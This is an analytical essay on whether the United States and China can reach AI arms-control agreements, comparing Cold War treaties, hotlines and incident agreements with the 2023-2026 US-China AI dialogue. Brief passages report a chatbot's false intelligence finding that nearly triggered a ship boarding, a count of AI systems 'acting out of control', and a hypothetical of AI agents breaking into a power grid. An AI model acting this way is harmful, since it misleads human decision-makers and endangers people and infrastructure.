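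The effect of these meetings on policy is hard to see. In 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and security that seems more likely to have had an influence. Its participants discussed military AI for years before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But American policy had required human involvement since at least 2022, so the American government did not need persuading. The dialogue may have helped on the Chinese side, but this is hard to check because, as with Pugwash, the talks and the government's deliberations were private.

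Soviet and American physicists had almost no way to discuss nuclear policy in 1957 other than Pugwash, whereas Chinese and American AI researchers already read each other's papers and attend many of the same conferences. A new dialogue is therefore less likely to introduce new arguments. It could still help by giving scientists a message that both governments will take seriously, but that depends on who attends. Millionshchikov was valuable because he was a well-connected sceptic. A meeting of people who already worry about AI can produce a strong statement without changing many minds.

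### Scientists who work for companies

Governments owned the important nuclear secrets, and many of the physicists at Pugwash advised those governments. The leading AI companies do not tell outsiders how they train their best models, so a professor at an AI dialogue may know less about the latest systems than a junior employee of OpenAI or Alibaba. But the employee probably cannot discuss them with a competitor, let alone a foreign one.

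This would matter less if scientists could argue from public information, as they did about missile defence, where anyone could follow the argument without knowing how an interceptor was built. But the dangers of a new AI model may only show up in tests inside the company that made it. Even if the company shared the results, experts might not agree on what they meant. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check, while attempts to work out what is happening inside an AI model do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

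Company researchers would have even more divided loyalties than the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, because they would have obligations to an employer as well as to a government and a profession. Their companies could help by agreeing in advance what staff may discuss, starting with accidents and test methods. Both governments would also have to promise not to treat those conversations as leaks of trade secrets or breaches of export controls.

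American and Chinese scientists could avoid some of the secrecy by working on models with open weights. Each side could run the same safety tests on the same published model in its own laboratory, then compare results without revealing anything new. They would learn whether they could agree on what counts as dangerous behaviour, and they would have the repeated contact that changed minds in 1964. But the most capable American models are closed, and a method that works on a published model may fail on a stronger one that only its developer can test.

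## How much ideology mattered

Fear of nuclear war, better satellites and worry about a West German bomb might have pushed any two nuclear rivals towards agreement, whatever their governments believed. But the treaties alone cannot show how much harder they were to reach because of ideology, or how many other treaties it prevented.

A hostile ideology could block an agreement in four ways. A government that thinks its rival's ideology excuses any lie will expect cheating and refuse to sign. One that wants the rival's system to collapse may reject any deal that helps the rival. Opponents at home can accuse leaders who compromise of betraying the cause. And a ruling party that stays in power by controlling information will be reluctant to admit inspectors, even if it intends to comply.

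The first three can also affect democracies. In December 1974 Congress tied normal trade terms for the Soviet Union to freer emigration, and the next month Moscow cancelled a trade agreement with the United States.

### Peaceful coexistence

The Soviet Communist Party had long held that war was inevitable as long as capitalism survived. In 1956, at Khrushchev's urging, a party congress dropped that belief and endorsed "peaceful coexistence" between states with different social systems. Khrushchev (1959) presented the policy to American readers in *On peaceful coexistence*, an article in Foreign Affairs. In *Peaceful Coexistence*, George Kennan (1960), the diplomat who had devised the American strategy of containing Soviet power, accused the Soviet leaders of insincerity. Another American official, in comments released by the CIA, saw a "double track" of peaceful relations between governments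 and hostile infiltration by communist parties.

In January 1961 Khrushchev openly described peaceful coexistence as a "form of intense economic, political and ideological struggle". The policy ruled out war between the two blocs, but Moscow continued to arm revolutionary movements.

Its sharpest critics were Chinese. In a letter of 14 June 1963, the Chinese Communist Party hinted that Soviet leaders were cowards in the face of imperialism. On 14 July, the day before Khrushchev received Harriman to negotiate the test ban, the newspaper Pravda printed the Soviet party leadership's reply, an open letter from the CPSU Central Committee (1963).

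The Soviet Central Committee argued that the atomic bomb "does not draw class distinctions". It said a war to destroy capitalism would kill millions of workers for every capitalist and leave nobody to build socialism in the ruins. When the Chinese party insisted that imperialists would always break their promises, the Committee answered that dealing with them was a matter of "sober calculation" rather than belief. Yet in the same letter it said it fully supported "the destruction of imperialism and capitalism", which it expected to achieve through class struggle.

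The letter is useful evidence because its intended readers were communists, so Soviet leaders had no reason to sound friendlier to Washington than they were. They defended agreements with a system they still meant to defeat. Their faith in victory even helped the case for agreements, because if capitalism was doomed anyway, the party could wait, and a nuclear war could only spoil the outcome.

The Central Committee was also defending a policy it had already chosen, so the letter does not show why Khrushchev chose it. Doctrine alone did not determine policy, since the Chinese and Soviet parties both claimed to follow Lenin but disagreed about coexistence. *Peaceful Coexistence*, published by People's Daily and Red Flag in December 1963, called their policies "diametrically opposed".

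### Communist China and capitalist France

By 1963 the Soviet Union and China, the two largest communist countries, were barely cooperating. According to the Central Committee, trade between them had fallen to nearly a third of its former volume in three years, and Soviet deliveries of complete industrial plants had fallen to a fortieth. The Soviet Union had promised to help China build a nuclear bomb, but China said the Soviets had torn up the agreement in June 1959.

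Beijing had also warned Moscow not to sign away China's right to nuclear weapons. When the superpowers agreed on the test ban, Peking Radio called it an attempt "to bind China hand and foot". The State Department denied that Washington and Moscow were working together to keep the bomb from China, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. But Kennedy had told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev did not take up the idea, though his government publicly discouraged a Chinese bomb. NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* reported an August Soviet statement that making two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy.

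China proposed a far more ambitious plan. On 31 July, Beijing called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons, the closure of all foreign military bases and an end to underground tests as well, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. The plan would have required China to give up little, since it had no bombs to destroy. When it tested one in October 1964, the Chinese Government again called the treaty "a big fraud" that protected the monopoly of the three powers that had negotiated it.

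France, an American ally, also refused to sign. The CIA's *Daily Report Supplement World Reaction Series*, which covered foreign broadcasts, noted that Moscow deplored the French position. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and still had an arsenal to develop.

| | Well-developed arsenal | Arsenal still to build |
|---|---|---|
| **Communist** | Soviet Union: signed | China: refused |
| **Western** | United States and Britain: signed | France: refused |

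All of these five countries' decisions can be predicted from the state of their weapons programmes, and none from their ideology. Five cases cannot prove a rule, but these countries had the most at stake, since most other signatories had no tests to give up.

Ideology still affected events. Some historians think the quarrel over doctrine was a main cause of the Sino-Soviet split, rather than a cover for rivalry. If they are right, ideology helped bring about the test ban by driving Moscow away from Beijing, which gave Moscow another reason to deal with Washington.

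### Was ideology weak, or had it softened?

If ideology never had much influence on these decisions, rivals could reach agreements even at the height of their hostility. But if ideology had already softened by 1963, the treaties are evidence only about rivals who have begun to accept each other.

The timing is consistent with the view that ideology softened before the superpowers cooperated. They signed no nuclear agreement under Stalin, who died in 1953, and the first came seven years after the Soviet Communist Party stopped teaching that war was inevitable. American politics had changed too. In the early 1950s Senator Joseph McCarthy was ruining careers with accusations of communist sympathies, but by 1963 President Kennedy could publicly ask Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union.

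Stalin, however, was capable of making deals with ideological enemies. In 1939 he signed a non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany, which had made anti-communism central to its creed, and in 1941 he joined the United States and Britain against it. Nuclear agreements may have come late for reasons other than ideology. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and remained far behind the United States for years afterward. The pact with Hitler also shows the risk of such deals, since Germany invaded the Soviet Union 22 months later.

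Between 1953 and 1963, Soviet leaders seem to have given up one belief rather than their whole ideology. They still regarded capitalism as illegitimate and expected to see it replaced, but they no longer thought a world war had to come first. The Test Ban Treaty was therefore an agreement between ideological enemies who had decided they could both survive their rivalry. A similar belief in Washington and Beijing may be the condition to look for, rather than friendlier opinions of each other's political systems.

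### The Baruch Plan and Open Skies

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

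Stalin's government would have had good reasons to reject the Baruch Plan even if it had not been communist. The plan would have stopped Soviet work on the bomb while the Americans kept their own bombs for an unspecified time, along with the knowledge of how to make more. France, a capitalist democracy, refused the test ban when it was behind in the same way. Ideology could also explain the Soviet refusal, since Stalin would have had to admit foreign inspectors to a closed country and capitalist states would have had a majority in the proposed international authority.

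At Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers exchange maps of their military installations and allow flights over each other's territory, a plan known as Open Skies. He later said he had known the Soviets would not accept. American analysts had much more to learn from the flights than Soviet analysts did. A Soviet attaché could already learn a lot about American bases from newspapers, maps and congressional hearings, while Americans could learn little about the Soviet Union without observing it directly.

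That imbalance came from the Soviet political system. The party controlled the press, travel and statistics because free information threatened its rule, and the same controls helped keep military secrets. Of the four ways ideology could block agreement, this one has the clearest evidence. But the superpowers could choose limits that satellites could check, and Gorbachev's government eventually decided that much of the secrecy was not worth keeping.

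The later history of Open Skies offers a rare chance to compare the same proposal under different ideologies. President George H.W. Bush revived it in 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to close parts of their territory to the flights, and the talks made little progress until the Soviet system was collapsing. In March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia and the United States signed an Open Skies treaty with NATO members and former Soviet allies. The end of communism evidently helped, although Russia was also weak and eager for Western aid. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, even though Russia had not returned to communism.

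### Counting the failures

People who cite the superpowers' treaties as evidence that ideology matters little usually leave out failures like these. Suppose that ideological enemies reach agreement in eight of 40 serious negotiations, while other rivals do so in 20 of 40. Ideology might then have reduced the success rate from 50 to 20 per cent, even though there would still be eight treaties to cite. If the other rivals had also agreed only eight times, the same eight treaties would be consistent with ideology making no difference.

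Nobody can fill in those figures for the Cold War. Many possible agreements were never negotiated, and officials had little reason to record ideas they thought hopeless. The comparison also requires rivals who had no ideological quarrel but resembled the superpowers in power, weapons and disputes, and history has no close match.

### The secret biological weapons programme

Some of the agreements listed as successes also failed. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had renounced its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of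 people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

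The Soviet government cheated most where it was least likely to get caught. Its leaders broke the convention with the programme, but they mostly kept the ABM Treaty, which they signed that same spring, apart from the radar at Krasnoyarsk. A nationwide missile defence needed huge radars that American satellites would find, whereas scientists could grow bacteria in an ordinary-looking building, and the convention provided for no inspectors. The programme is the best evidence for the view that a communist government will sign a treaty only to break it, but ideology cannot explain why the same leaders treated the two treaties so differently.

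Ideology probably made the Soviet cheating easier to hide and to justify. A biological weapons programme of that size would have been far harder to conceal in a country with a free press and opposition parties. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later said he and his colleagues had assumed that the American renunciation was a trick and that the United States was hiding a programme too. Their own leaders' deception would have made that seem more plausible.

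### Treaties as a way to compete

Calling the treaties cooperation may misrepresent what governments wanted from them. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer's study of the ABM Treaty, distinguishes three aims, each based on a different theory of why wars happen.

| Aim | Supposed cause of war | What an agreement should do | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Arms makers, armed forces and the attitudes they promote | Reduce weapons and weaken the groups that want them | One step in a long campaign |
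| Stability | Weapons that reward whoever attacks first | Ban those weapons and protect each side's ability to retaliate | Permanently |
| Advantage | Aggressive or ideologically driven states | Hold back the dangerous state's weapons more than one's own | As long as it helps |

The third aim follows from ideological hostility. An official who thinks a rival's political system makes it dangerous has good reason to want a treaty that keeps the rival's weapons weak. Laird and Packard thought this way about missile defence. Hostility can therefore lead people to seek arms control as well as to oppose it.

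Two rivals cannot both gain on each other in the same respect, but Maurer lists several reasons both might still sign an agreement. One may deceive the other. A leader in political trouble may accept poor terms to secure a success at home. The two may also want different things. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan only six tons of battleships for every ten the United States had, but it made Japan more secure in its own region because the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Finally, the two may disagree about the future and each expect to gain the advantage.

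If the rivals often used treaties to compete, it is easier to argue that ideological enemies can agree, because they do not have to trust or even tolerate each other first. But the treaties are then weaker evidence that enemies will restrain themselves for the common good. A government that signs for advantage will leave once the advantage runs out, and it will not offer a limit that would take away a lead it expects to keep. Maurer does not think advantage was the only motive. In the 1980s, disarmament campaigners joined the ABM Treaty's original supporters because they saw the treaty as a first step towards deep cuts.

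An AI agreement could attract a similar mixture of supporters. American hawks might accept a limit that slowed Chinese laboratories more than American ones, and Chinese officials might accept the same limit if they thought they needed the time to catch up. But if both governments agreed on which of them would benefit, the one that expected to lose would refuse.

### Domestic upheaval

On 10 September 1987, while President Reagan was in Miami to meet Pope John Paul II, his advisers argued about how to verify the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and whether the new leaders in Moscow really intended to accept limits. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan too, and in late 1986 they noted his falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales and his party's losses in the midterm elections. The two leaders signed the treaty in December 1987.

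Vaynman, who tells the story, thinks the doubts on both sides helped. In her theory, a change of leader or public unrest makes arms control more likely because foreign governments become less sure how the state will behave. Rivals who had been certain the other would cheat become willing to risk an agreement, with intrusive inspections as protection. Friendlier states that had relied on informal restraint become less sure of each other and hedge with a written agreement and some exchange of information.

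Invented numbers can illustrate how one change can have both effects. Suppose having no restraint is worth 0 to a state, while mutual restraint is worth 10 if its rival complies and −30 if the rival cheats. Exchanging reports changes the values of restraint to 9 and −12. Inspections change them to 6 and −4, because they cost money and expose secrets but catch cheating early.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Exchange of reports | Intrusive inspections | Best choice |
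|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.2 | 8.6 | 5.8 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | Exchange of reports |
| 50% | −10.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 | Intrusive inspections |
| 90% | −26.0 | −9.9 | −3.0 | No agreement |

In this account, ideology blocks agreement when it makes people too certain that the other side will cheat, and upheaval helps by shaking that certainty. A state that had put the risk of cheating at 90 per cent only has to become unsure, even if it still doesn't believe that its enemy has become honest.

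Vaynman tested an earlier version of the theory in her 2014 dissertation, using data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After allowing for other causes of arms control, she found that leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely. Their effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relations, as the theory predicts.

The statistical comparison matters because single cases are easy to fit to the theory. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, so almost any treaty comes soon after some political change. The Test Ban Treaty fits the theory less well, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had dealt with each other for more than two years, and the Cuban missile crisis looks like a better explanation. Upheaval can also bring someone more hostile to power, but Vaynman's claim is about the average effect.

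China has had the same leader since 2012, while the United States has changed presidents three times. In her terms, China has more reason to be unsure about the United States than the reverse. American officials who are certain that China would cheat may not reconsider until there is a political change there, and they cannot control when that happens.

### New START after communism

If ideology had been the main obstacle to arms control, agreements between Washington and Moscow should have become much easier after 1991, and for a while they did. New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Soviet leaders before Gorbachev would not have accepted that many inspections.

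New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Inspections had stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States also disagreed about missile defence and about whether to bring in other nuclear powers.

Russia no longer wants to replace capitalism with communism everywhere. President Putin describes the West as a hostile and decadent civilisation, so ideological differences remain, but they are surely smaller than in 1972. That year the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty during a war in which Moscow was arming America's enemy. In the 2020s a similar situation helped to end arms control. Smaller ideological differences may have made inspections easier to accept, but they did not keep inspections going once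 the two governments' interests conflicted strongly enough.

### How deep the conflict with China is

The Chinese Communist Party has not given up its doctrine. In 2013 Xi told senior officials that capitalism was bound to die out and socialism to win, and a Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes him as a Marxist-Leninist. The party also treats Western ideas about elections and a free press as a threat to its rule. But it does not run a worldwide movement of revolutionary parties as Moscow did, and China trades with the United States far more than the Soviet Union ever did.

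American hostility to the Chinese system varies with the administration. In 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that if the free world did not change communist China, communist China would change it. The second Trump administration has talked less about ideology. Its 2025 AI plan mentions China only twice, and its 2026 defence strategy describes a "decent peace" with China as possible.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who wrote the July essay for the National Institute for Public Policy that accuses Beijing of planning to cheat, criticize both documents in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that technology races come from incompatible political goals, which no agreement can remove. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* that states this opposed cannot agree on meaningful limits.

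The weak limits in most Cold War treaties give Gray some support. The 1987 treaty is harder for him to explain because it led the superpowers to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. But Gorbachev was already changing Soviet ideology by then.

The argument that China would cheat depends on more than ideology, since no Chinese court could hold companies to a treaty against the party's wishes. Dodge and Hochberg also say that China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. An American engineer who learned of a forbidden training run could go to a reporter or Congress, but a Chinese engineer who did so would risk prison. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a closed state can hide when nobody checks whether it is complying with a treaty.

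But this argument is much weaker against limits that outsiders can monitor than against agreements that rely on each government to police itself. Dodge and Hochberg reply that no one can verify limits on AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing email. That is a good reason not to regulate each use of a model by treaty, but it does not rule out counting chips or large data centres.

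They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, software and expertise. That policy needs no trust in Beijing, but it is also vulnerable to cheating. They themselves cite a suspected fraud in Singapore involving servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought to use such chips through cloud services. A fair comparison would weigh an imperfect agreement against imperfect export controls and allow for using both.

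### Democracy against autocracy

American AI companies often describe their work as part of a contest between political systems. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies being first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and contrasted "democratic" American AI with "autocratic" Chinese AI. It used the rivalry to support every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules.

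Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks such language makes the danger worse. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China was not racing towards AGI. Its leaders had not made AGI a national project and wanted to spread AI through the economy. The real race, they said, was between American companies, which used the threat of China to resist regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also links talk of an arms race to weaker American rules. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged that China did not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence".

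Chinese intentions may be harder to read than this suggests. Several Chinese laboratories say they are pursuing AGI, and China's latest five-year plan calls for exploring ways to develop it. A government short of advanced chips also has a reason to play down a race it is losing. American rhetoric is also more than a sales pitch, since people can sincerely fear what the Chinese Communist Party would do with very powerful AI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds that governments' concern about AI's military uses is a major driver of the comparison with the Cold War.

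The rhetoric can still make compromise politically harder at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives examples from both countries. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. At a meeting in Shanghai the previous summer, a Chinese participant said that the American plan's references to "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

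How much ideology matters for diplomacy is less certain. Bessent wrote in response to Sanders that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, but within months he was leading the talks with China. And if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that American companies are mainly racing one another, they would probably keep racing even if they stopped mentioning China, though they would have one less argument against regulation.

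Some of the rhetoric goes beyond winning to changing the rival's political system. Transformer describes Amodei's 2024 strategy, in which a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then turn to liberal democracy and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. Khrushchev could sign treaties with capitalists because he thought communism would win if both sides avoided a war. A Chinese leader who believed Amodei's plan was American policy would have less reason to wait, since falling behind in AI could end the party's rule. So far the plan is a company executive's proposal, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in converting China to democracy.

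## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Since 2023, American and Chinese leaders have agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about AI accidents, and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. They have not agreed to limit anything either country builds. The closest Cold War precedents are therefore the superpowers' modest agreements on communication and safety rather than their treaties.

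### From San Francisco to Beijing

Fudan University traces the official dialogue to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. Officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024, mainly about military uses of AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the talks' poor result on mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

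In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government's policy depended on the other's, and MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement left both countries free to use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, so an AI error could still mislead the person deciding.

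An announcement by Anthropic helped revive the talks under President Trump. On 7 April 2026 the company said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their defences, but none was Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

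Trump and Xi met in Beijing the next month. A Chinese spokesman quoted in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* said they "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors".

### Two versions of the September agreement

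Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York in September, days before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI and said it took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The arrangement gives AI a place in talks that both governments already value. But it puts trade negotiators in charge, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue.

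The two governments then published slightly different accounts of what their presidents had agreed. Lonergan quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it an "AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it.

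The two texts match on substance. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Xinhua adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Neither text mentions rules for AI developers, and Trump did not want any. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump's Treasury secretary was proposing a formal warning system to China that same week.

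### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Some people in China hoped for more. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state media, proposed a shared scale for grading AI risks, along with rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one.

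Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

The next day Bessent announced a further understanding in a television interview. He first said that, under the understanding, people would always have a part in "any military decisions" made by SI, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover an AI system choosing a single target for a drone, but the second might not. Outsiders cannot tell from Bessent's spoken account which version the presidents accepted, or whether Xi would describe the understanding the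 same way. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Human involvement may also be too weak a safeguard. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If CNN's account is accurate, humans were involved at every stage but still nearly boarded the ship because most of them believed the chatbot.

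It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that is different from a meeting of officials to compare testing methods. Five days later, Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still discussing what the next round should cover, and a caption to the article described that round as due in November. Neither government is known to have published an account of such a meeting. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

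### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that a telegraph company's messenger collected his coded reports by bicycle. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, soon known as the hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, because written messages gave each leader time to think and were less likely to be misunderstood.

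The hotline proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it from carriers in the Mediterranean. The Soviet navy was watching those carriers and might have taken the flights for an attack, so Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing.

The accidents agreement of September 1971 specified when to send such warnings. Each superpower had to notify the other immediately if an accidental or unauthorised incident might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of war. It also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning system if they created the same risk, and to announce in advance the launch of any missile that would travel beyond its territory towards the other country. Both promised to maintain their safeguards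 against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with dangerous behaviour by ships and aircraft. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The new rules required captains to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review the latest complaints, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

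| Measure | Danger | What the two sides had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Slow messages in a crisis | Maintain a direct link between the capitals |
| Accidents agreement (1971) | An accident or false alarm that looks like an attack | Report listed events immediately |
| Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | Collisions and mock attacks | Follow set rules and review incidents every year |
| AI incident channel (2026) | Serious incidents involving AI | Not yet public |

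None of these measures reduced the number of weapons either side could build. Lonergan places the American and Chinese steps in the same tradition and does not call them arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of AI power, or include any means of verification or enforcement.

The Cold War agreements of 1971 and 1972 were firmer, however, because they imposed written obligations on both governments. The AI dialogue so far consists of a promise to talk and a channel without published rules. China also has a poor record of answering calls in a crisis. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

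### Which incidents to report

The AI channel has no published equivalent of the 1971 list. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. According to Huxiu, the two sides also disagree about who should decide what counts as a serious national security threat, and China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

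The choice of threshold matters because AI systems misbehave often. Huxiu cites a British organisation, CLTR, that recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026. If the two countries had reported all of them, they would have exchanged about ten alerts a day, and officials would soon have stopped reading them carefully. Reporting one case in a hundred would have reduced this to about three alerts that month, but someone would have had to decide which cases were important enough to report.

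Governments also need a reason to report AI incidents. Under the 1971 agreement, a superpower that stayed silent about an accidental missile launch risked nuclear retaliation. But a laboratory that confines a dangerous AI agent to its own buildings may lose nothing by staying silent, while a report would embarrass it and might reveal how capable its models are.

Silence would be riskier if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered the attack, and Washington would want to correct them quickly. Cross-border attacks are therefore the most promising subject for a first list. A warning could include technical evidence for the other side to check against its own records, just as the Soviet navy could see the aircraft that the hotline message explained.

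An AI version of the Incidents at Sea agreement could cover how armed forces use AI near each other. Each side might promise, for example, to check any AI-generated report against independent evidence before its forces stopped the other's ships. Outsiders could not verify that promise, but officers could discuss failures at a yearly meeting. China might still resist, because its officials have long suspected that safety rules for close encounters mainly make it easier for American forces to operate near China.

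### Technical exchange or limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain modest. Technical experts from both governments would meet often and share how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and faulty advice to operators of power stations and other vital systems. Neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's, an approach MacCarthy and Schonander call "parallel" action, borrowing the term from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They would keep chip controls out of the talks. They would let experts discuss how to make open models more secure, but would not have American officials press China to restrict its own, because China would see that as an attempt to hold it back.

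Parallel action is attractive because neither government has to trust the other, but it secures only the restraint that each would choose anyway. In the racing game with invented payoffs, both states raced if one put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other at 20. Officials who ran the same tests might come to agree about the danger, and a confident government might become more cautious. But if both concluded that the chance was 5 per cent, each would still gain by racing, and exchanging views would not stop them.

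MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines only after gradual confidence-building had restored some trust. The Cold War gives little support for that order. The superpowers agreed on the hotline less than seven weeks before they signed the Test Ban Treaty. The accidents agreement came out of the same talks as the ABM Treaty, and the superpowers signed the Incidents at Sea agreement the day before they signed the ABM Treaty. The same political opening seems to have produced both the small and large agreements, so American and Chinese officials could reasonably work on both at once.

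Finke examines a much more ambitious step, an agreement in which the NATO countries and China would cap the computing power used to train a model. Governments might refuse a cap if they feared it would last forever, so he asks how it should end. None of the treaties he surveyed, including the ABM Treaty and the NPT, set criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had served its purpose. They mostly covered early withdrawal by individual members.

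Finke recommends a cap with a fixed initial period. A new organisation would use that time to work out the conditions under which developers could safely train larger models, and the parties would then raise the limit in stages. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, to give the others time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

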